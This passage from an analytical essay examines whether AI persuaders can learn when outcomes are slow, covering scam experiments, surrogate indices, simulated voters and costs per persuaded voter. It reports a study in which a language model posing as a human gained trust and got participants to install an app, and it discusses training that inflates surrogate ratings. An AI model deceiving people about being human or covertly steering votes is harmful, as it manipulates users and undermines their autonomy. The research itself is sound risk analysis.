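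The effect was also stronger when cotton prices were high and weaker when peanut prices were high, and the researchers could not determine why. According to the abstract of a working-paper version of *The Reach of Radio*, the rebels looted more in response to losing fighters, a harm that a count of defections would miss.

These studies of mayors, legislators and rebels show how hard it is to learn from such decisions. They do not measure how well an AI system would persuade the people who make them, because humans produced the messages in all of the studies.

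### Investments and long-running scams

For investments, the delay depends on what the persuader wants. An adviser who earns a commission knows at once whether the client has transferred the money, while the client may need years to find out whether the advice was good. A system rewarded for transfers would therefore get quick feedback, but none about whether its clients benefited.

The Google DeepMind experiments provide some AI evidence on investment, but participants put only bonus money into fictitious funds and decided during the session.

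Large private investments are also rare. Suppose investors fund 2% of the start-ups that pitch to them, and a better pitch would double that. By Lehr's rule, a test would need about 1,200 pitches of each version. A founder might speak to only 50 investors, some of whom would discuss the pitch with each other.

People often commit large sums only after they trust someone, and fraudsters exploit this. In a romance-baiting scam, the fraudster befriends or courts a victim by text for weeks or months before asking them to invest in a fake scheme. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, tested whether a language model could build such trust. For seven days, 22 participants, mostly from a university, exchanged texts with two partners they believed were people, but one was a language model. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a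 harmless app.

The model persuaded 46% of participants (about ten people) to install an app, and the human partners persuaded 18% (about four). Participants also rated the model as more trustworthy (p = 0.007). Gressel and colleagues call the difference in installations significant, but with so few people this depends on how many installed both apps. If everyone who installed the human's app also installed the model's, an exact test for paired data gives p = 0.03. If even one person installed only the human's app, p is at least 0.07.

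The partners also recommended different apps, a puzzle game from the human and a productivity tool from the model, so some participants may simply have preferred the tool. No money was at stake, and Gressel and colleagues do not treat the 46% as a forecast of how many people would lose money. The study still makes it plausible that a model can keep up a relationship for a week and then get people to act on a request. The single-session experiments could not test this.

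The model scored higher than the other partner on both trust and installation, but two partners are too few to establish whether trust would predict which of several similar models gets more people to act. Detecting a 10-point difference between two models in compliance with the request would take about 400 people per model, and each round would last a week.

Criminal groups that run scams avoid the main difficulty of influencing ministers because they approach many people at once and know exactly how much each one pays. A delay of weeks or months therefore slows their learning but doesn't prevent it.

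### Whether a lesson carries over to the next target

A persuader with only one chance at a target has to learn from other people's decisions. The studies differ in how many decisions they observed and how long the results took.

| Study | Decisions observed | Delay | Main limit on applying the lesson elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hjort and colleagues | Adoption in about 1,470 municipalities | 15–24 months | A cheap and uncontroversial policy |
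| Butler and Nickerson | Votes of at most 112 legislators | Within one special session | Polling results, not arguments for one side |
| Camp and colleagues | Public support from 81 to 210 legislators per experiment | Within one legislative session | Bills that were mostly final |
| Armand and colleagues | 2,073 returns from one armed group | Unknown for any one message, with data from 2008 to 2015 | An amnesty and local prices that may not exist elsewhere |
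| Gressel and colleagues | Two requests to each of 22 people | 7 days | A harmless request with no money at stake |

More data can improve the estimate of a message's average effect, but the next target may not be average. Let τ be the standard deviation of the true effect from one target to another, and SE the standard error of the estimated average. The typical error in predicting the effect on a new target is then:

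prediction error = √(τ² + SE²)

Suppose the session for mayors raises the chance of adoption by 10 points on average, and τ is also 10 points. With Hjort and colleagues' standard error of 5.3, the prediction error is 11.3 points. An infinitely large study would reduce it only to 10. If the effects followed a normal distribution, the session would make about one mayor in six less likely to adopt the policy, and the average effect would not identify which ones.

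The real value of τ is unknown. Hjort and colleagues ran 14 tests for differences between types of mayor and municipality, and one was significant at the 10% level, about as many as chance would produce. Their sample was too small to rule out substantial differences. The formula also assumes that the next target comes from the same population. A finance minister considering a controversial tax break comes from a different one, and a persuader has no data to calculate the additional error.

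To reduce τ, the persuader needs information about the particular target, such as a minister's past decisions or her objections during a meeting. An AI system could respond to those objections immediately, as it does with a voter. But her reactions are only proxies for her decision, and she may listen politely to an argument she has already rejected.

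## Substitutes for slow feedback

A persuader who can't wait for an election, or who will meet a minister only once, may look for a substitute for the real outcome. Similarly, a cancer drug trial may take years to show whether patients live longer, so researchers often measure tumour size instead. A developer of persuasive AI could infer the later effect from an early measurement, test messages on simulated people, or rely on a model's general ability without feedback on outcomes.

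### When an early measurement can replace the outcome

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice stated when a surrogate, such as tumour size, can replace the outcome that a trial is really about. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, write his condition as:

W ⊥ Y | S, X

W records whether a person got the message, Y is the later outcome, S is the surrogate and X is what researchers knew about the person beforehand. The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of", and the bar means "given". Among people with the same surrogate and background, those who got the message must therefore have the same outcomes as those who did not.

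Suppose two voters with the same background both rate a candidate 60 out of 100 in September. One has just talked with the campaign's agent, and the other with a chatbot about recycling. Prentice's condition requires them to be equally likely to vote for the candidate in November.

The condition fails if the message affects the vote in a way that the rating doesn't measure. For example, an agent that helps a supporter plan her trip to the polling station may make her more likely to vote without changing her opinion of the candidate. The condition can also fail if something missing from X, such as party loyalty, affects both the rating and the vote.

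### The surrogate index

One early measurement rarely captures everything a message does, so Athey and colleagues combine several into a single prediction, which they call a surrogate index. The method has four steps:

1. Collect old records that contain people's backgrounds, early measurements and later outcomes. The records need not show who received a message.
2. Fit a model of E[Y | S, X], the average outcome among people with a given set of early measurements and a given background.
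3. Run a new randomised trial and collect only the backgrounds and early measurements.
4. Use the model to predict each participant's outcome, then compare the average predictions:

estimated effect = average prediction in the message group − average prediction in the control group

The simplest version of the model is a weighted sum. Suppose that in old records, turnout is 0.2 percentage points higher for each extra point of candidate rating and 0.3 points higher for each extra point of stated likelihood of voting. If a new conversation raises ratings by 4 points and stated likelihood by 2, the predicted rise in turnout is 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4 points.

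The prediction is right on average if three assumptions hold. The first is that the new trial is free of confounding, which random assignment ensures. The second is Prentice's condition. The third is that people with the same background and early measurements have the same outcomes in the old records as in the new trial. Researchers can't test the last two with these two data sets alone, because nobody in either set has both a known message and a known outcome.

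Athey and colleagues tested the index on a job-training experiment that followed people at four California sites for nine years. They used data from Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, without the information on who had received the training, to learn how employment, earnings and welfare payments in the first six quarters predicted later employment. They then applied what they had learned to Riverside, whose later results they had set aside. The predicted long-term effect was close to the real one. Its standard error was 35% smaller than if they had waited for the nine-year results, which is equivalent to having 2.4 times as many participants. The index is more precise because it leaves out variation in later employment that the early measurements do not predict.

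This is encouraging, but the surrogate and the outcome in this test were the same kind of behaviour. People who have a job after 18 months often still have one years later. An opinion in September and a vote in November are less alike. Athey and colleagues don't claim that one success proves the method, and recommend building a library of surrogates that have matched long-term results in several studies. Campaigns that choose advertisements by survey lack this kind of support because they rely on an assumption about election-day effects that Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues believed no one had tested.

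Companies have tested surrogates more often because they eventually see what their customers do. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) tested the surrogate index on past experiments at Netflix. The index identified enough of the changes with real long-term benefits to make more, shorter tests worth the loss of reliability, under assumptions the paper calls relatively reasonable.

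*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) used an index to decide which customers a company should target. With one month of data, the index gave estimates of the effect on 18-month revenue that were indistinguishable from the real results. But targeting customers by their revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably improve on the company's existing practice. The benefit in this case came from learning how early behaviour related to later revenue.

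A persuader can build an index only from recorded outcomes. After November 2026 the Parsi campaign could match its voter scores to official turnout records and build an index for the next election, although an index based on 400 conversations would be very imprecise. Vote choice is secret, so for that the campaign would have to ask people how they had voted. A lobbyist trying to persuade a finance minister has no large set of similar cases to use. The index therefore removes much of the delay for sellers and some of it for turnout campaigns, but it does little for persuaders whose outcomes are secret or happen only once.

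### A message that raises support in surveys and loses votes

A treatment can improve a surrogate and still make the outcome worse, even when people with better surrogates have better outcomes. This is called the surrogate paradox. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) gives the example of a change to an online service that strongly increases use among people who were unlikely to cancel and slightly reduces it among people who were very likely to cancel. The change raises total use but reduces the number of subscribers.

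The same can happen in a campaign. Suppose 1,000 voters get a message and 1,000 do not. Half of each group are loyal party voters. Some of them tell surveys that they are undecided, but 90% vote for the party's candidate whichever answer they give. The other half are waverers, and 80% of those who say they will support the candidate do so, compared with 20% of the rest.

| Voters | Say they support, control | Say they support, message | Vote for candidate, control | Vote for candidate, message |
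|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 loyal voters | 300 | 450 | 450 | 450 |
| 500 waverers | 250 | 200 | 250 | 220 |
| Total | 550 | 650 | 700 | 670 |

The message excites loyal voters and puts off some waverers. Stated support rises by 10 percentage points, but the candidate's share of the vote falls by 3 points. In the control group, 85% of people who said they would support the candidate voted for him, compared with 51% of those who did not say so. A surrogate index fitted to that group would therefore predict a gain of 3.4 points.

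Here the message affects votes only through the surrogate, stated support. The prediction is wrong because the data don't distinguish loyal voters from waverers. If the campaign had recorded party loyalty as part of X, the index would have accounted for the fact that a loyal voter's answer makes no difference to her vote, and it would have predicted the 3-point loss correctly. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes a version of the method for cases in which researchers have not observed such a characteristic.

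The numbers are invented, but in the petition studies, too, existing supporters and other people responded differently.

### How training can break a surrogate

Even a surrogate that has predicted well for years may stop doing so once a developer trains a model to raise it. Athey and colleagues use clicks as an example. Suppose a company's advertisements used to be informative, and people who clicked on them often went on to buy. If the company then switches to clickbait, clicks go up, but the new visitors have no interest in the product. People now click for different reasons, so the old records are no longer comparable with the new ones.

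A simple model shows how fast this can happen. Suppose a message's effect on ratings has two independent parts: conviction, which carries over to the vote, and courtesy, which does not. When a developer picks the message with the highest ratings, the expected share of its advantage that comes from conviction is:

share = variance of conviction / (variance of conviction + variance of courtesy)

If conviction and courtesy each have a standard deviation of 1 point across messages, conviction accounts for half the variance in ratings. Training on ratings rewards both, so the model will tend to improve whichever is easier to raise. Suppose it finds many new ways to please listeners, and the standard deviation of courtesy rises to 3 points. Conviction's share of the variance falls to 1/(1 + 9), or 10%, and its correlation with ratings falls from 0.71 to 0.32. The best messages get higher ratings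 than before, so training would seem to be going well by the developer's own figures. Meta and Baidu had this problem when they trained models to write advertisements.

Athey and colleagues suggest using several surrogates. Visitors fooled by clickbait probably won't stay long, so clicks and time on the website together are harder to inflate than clicks alone. A persuader could combine ratings with stated intentions and a second survey a week later. The other remedy is to refit the index whenever new outcomes arrive. An online shop can do that every month, but a campaign has to wait for the next election, and the model may go through many rounds of training on the old index before then.

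### Simulated audiences

Language models can also simulate the audience. A developer could have one answer a question as a 58-year-old nurse from Ohio would, show it a message, and record whether its answer changes. Doing this a million times takes hours and costs far less than surveying a million people.

In a simulation, the developer can also rerun a conversation with one message changed and see how the voter's decision changes, which is impossible with real voters. This would solve the credit assignment problem if the simulation were accurate.

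The best-known evidence in favour comes from Luke Hewitt, who also led the study of Swayable's advertising tests. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), he and his colleagues had GPT-4 simulate the answers of representative Americans in 70 survey experiments, which had 105,165 real participants and 476 treatment effects. The correlation between predicted and real effects was 0.85, and 0.90 for unpublished studies, which GPT-4 could not have seen in training.

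These correlations are high enough to make simulation useful for planning surveys. But they cover experiments on many different subjects, and telling a strong treatment from a weak one across subjects is easier than ranking eight appeals for the same petition. The measured effects were also mostly changes in survey answers. If survey answers are a poor guide to votes, GPT-4's predictions would be too, even if they were perfect.

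*AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans* (Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes, 2025), a study of environmental behaviour, had a much less encouraging result. It compared three audiences of about 1,200 each: real Americans, simulated copies of them with the same characteristics and attitudes, and synthetic people with invented profiles. Each participant read a statement or had a five-round chat about climate change and single-use plastic. The table gives some of the average changes, as a percentage of each scale.

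| Measure | Real people | Simulated copies | Synthetic people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention to act sustainably | +0.7 | +10.7 | +18.7 |
| Sustainable consumption scale | +1.7 | +13.9 | +24.6 |
| Support for climate policies | +1.4 | +5.0 | +10.1 |
| Self-reported behaviour | +0.1 | −20.9 | −16.6 |

The simulated copies' intentions changed about 15 times as much as real people's. The last row shows a different kind of error. Participants reported their plastic use before and after a single session, so their answers should have stayed about the same. Real people's answers did, but the simulated copies' answers changed by about a fifth of the scale. Doudkin and colleagues suspect that the models gave answers that seemed socially desirable.

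A developer choosing between messages cares more about how they rank, and the study is less clear about that. Across the four persuasion strategies, changes in synthetic people's self-reported behaviour correlated at −0.97 with changes in real people's (p = 0.03). But there were only four data points, and the strategies made almost no difference to real people, so their order among real people was probably mostly noise. The study is therefore only weak evidence that simulation reversed the ranking, though it is strong evidence that simulation exaggerated the effects.

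Doudkin and colleagues had also used simulation to choose those strategies, testing seven in 15,000 simulated interactions and keeping the four that looked most effective. One of the three they dropped presented scientific information. Since they never tried the rejected strategies on real people, no one can tell whether those would have worked better. In the UK AI Security Institute's experiments with real people, however, the most persuasive prompt relied on facts and evidence. Those experiments concerned political opinions, and a strategy that changes them may not change how people use plastic.

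Some safety tests already use simulated voters to measure how persuasive a model is. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) had various models try to steer a simulated voter, played by OpenAI's o4-mini, towards a randomly chosen position. Nearly all the models succeeded more than half the time. In the American election experiment by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, real voters' support for the candidate the bot argued for rose by only 1.4 to 2.1 percentage points. The tasks differ, but the contrast suggests that o4-mini is much easier to persuade than a person. A model trained to persuade this simulated voter might learn arguments that work only on o4-mini.

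Simulation makes it easy to compare many messages, but the benefit is limited if simulated answers predict behaviour poorly. If they predicted it no better than opinions did in the larger petition study, then under the earlier assumptions about how much messages differ, choosing the best of a million messages by simulation would gain about 1.8 points, compared with 2.8 for choosing the best of eight by their true effects.

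The useful test for a persuader would compare simulated acts with recorded ones. For example, researchers could ask simulated people to sign the petitions from the earlier experiments and check whether the same strategies got the most signatures, although eight strategies would again be too few.

### What general ability can do without feedback

Developers can train models on surrogates and simulations, but frontier models already persuade people well with a prompt alone. In 2025, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues reported in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* that language models could write political messages as persuasive as those written by humans. They compared 720 messages from 24 models on 10 American issues and found diminishing returns from larger models.

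In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued that undocumented immigrants should qualify for the lower college fees that states charge residents. The conversation raised support by 0.36 points on a five-point scale at first and 0.21 points five weeks later. A three-minute video of a teacher, which had worked unusually well in earlier research, raised it by 0.35 and 0.20 points. In a second experiment on three issues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds, and slightly worse on the average rating.

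These models did not learn from the votes or purchases of the people they talked with, but they can use lessons that other people learned from slow feedback. Chen and colleagues wrote their prompts using training materials from earlier experiments on persuasive conversations, including field experiments with door-to-door canvassers. The models were also trained on a great deal of writing about selling and campaigning.

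The evidence for general ability covers opinions and acts that take little effort or money, such as signing a petition or giving away part of a £1 bonus. Extra training on feedback has so far produced small gains on those outcomes, both for frontier models with the UK AI Security Institute's reward model and for AdLlama. Better training methods might produce larger gains.

It is unknown whether the same ability extends to acts that take money or effort. One argument that it does is that people also manage with little feedback. A merger negotiator may see only a few dozen results in a career and has to rely on an understanding of people gained mostly elsewhere. A model with a similar understanding could do the same. Against this, the AI debt collectors did worse than human callers, though they may have been much weaker than current models.

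Prompted models have changed people's opinions and persuaded them to take small actions, so outcome feedback is not necessary for either. There is no such evidence for votes, large investments or policy decisions. A model might already be good at influencing these, but its developer would have to wait for the outcomes to find out.

### A small effect on a very large audience

Some researchers argue that an influencer can have a large effect without being exceptionally persuasive. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* starts from a simple product:

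total effect = number of people reached × average effect per person

The essay argues that reach varies far more than persuasiveness. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, while the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times as persuasive as the average one. Swayable's tests fit this pattern, since an advertisement one standard deviation better than average was only about 50% more persuasive. A message that persuades one in a thousand people who see it wins over 10,000 if ten million see it, while a message five times as persuasive wins over only 500 if 100,000 see it.

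A platform can measure a post's reach within hours by counting views and shares, so a developer could train a model to write posts that spread, even without knowing how anyone voted. If exposure matters more than persuasiveness, this fast feedback measures the more important factor.

The argument depends on how persuasiveness changes as reach grows. A post that reaches 20 times as many people but is a tenth as persuasive to each of them still has twice the total effect. But if the post slightly annoys the average reader, a larger audience loses the campaign more votes, as in the surrogate paradox. Views and shares would not reveal this loss, so the persuader would still need to know whether the effect is positive or negative, though not its exact size.

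### The cost of each persuaded voter

Reaching people also costs money, and they can ignore a chatbot more easily than an advertisement they have to sit through. Chen and colleagues tried several ways of getting people to talk with a chatbot and compared the costs with those of unskippable YouTube advertisements.

| Method | Cost per view or conversation | Assumed lasting effect (percentage points) | Cost per persuaded voter |
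|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Chatbot, people recruited by a Meta advertisement | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, same method plus a $1 payment | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, people recruited on Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

Hedrih (2026) reports in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* that the journal version gives the chatbot range as $48 to $75.

A "persuaded voter" here is someone who supports the fee policy about five weeks later and would not have done so otherwise. Chen and colleagues call each of these people a vote, but they did not observe anyone voting, and people can change their minds about college fees and still vote for the same party.

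The comparison also adjusts the two methods' effects very differently. The 5-point effect comes from the survey experiment, where people had to watch the video or talk with the chatbot. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of the advertisement's effect would remain in the real world, then used the lowest answer, 1%, for advertisements while assuming that chatbots would keep 100% of their effect. They acknowledge that this could overstate how well chatbots work.

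At the median expert's answer of 14%, an advertisement would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than any of the chatbots. If both methods kept the same share of their survey effects, whatever that share was, chatbots would cost roughly 50 to 75 times as much per persuaded voter as advertisements.

Field evidence suggests that the 1% figure is more realistic for advertising in elections. According to the Cato Institute's brief, the Facebook and Instagram experiment in 2020 ruled out a gain of more than 30 net votes per $1,000, so each vote cost at least $33. The $7 figure is inconsistent with this if a changed policy opinion counts as a vote. There is no similar evidence on how much of a chatbot's effect survives outside a survey. If half of the effect survived, chatbots would cost between $96 and $147 per persuaded voter and would have little or no advantage.

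Finding enough people is also difficult. Prolific has about 110,000 active American users, so a chatbot that talked with all of them would persuade about 5,500. Of the 8,253 people who saw the Meta advertisement that offered payment, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot, which is close to the response rate for Vector's political texts. Chen and colleagues estimate that showing the advertisement to 130 million American adults would produce 1.1 million such conversations and persuade about 57,000 people. A month of YouTube advertisements would persuade 21,000. They warn that the 57,000 figure may be too high, because people may respond more readily to a university than to a campaign.

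The UK AI Security Institute is also unsure to what extent people will have long, detailed political conversations outside a survey. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that most people will still read little political news even if they use AI widely, and that it will remain difficult to change public opinion lastingly on a large scale.

The costs would be much lower for a company that already runs a popular chatbot, because it does not have to pay people to start a conversation. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that six leading chatbots had 121 million daily users in March 2025. If an assistant moved the vote choice of 50 million users by 0.1 percentage points, it would change 50,000 votes. The operator has enough users to detect an effect that small but no access to their votes, so it could change an election without being able to measure its effect.

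Wide reach does not help a persuader who needs the signature of one particular person, such as a finance minister or a general. A message that changes one mind in a hundred can win thousands of votes, but it will almost certainly fail to persuade that person.
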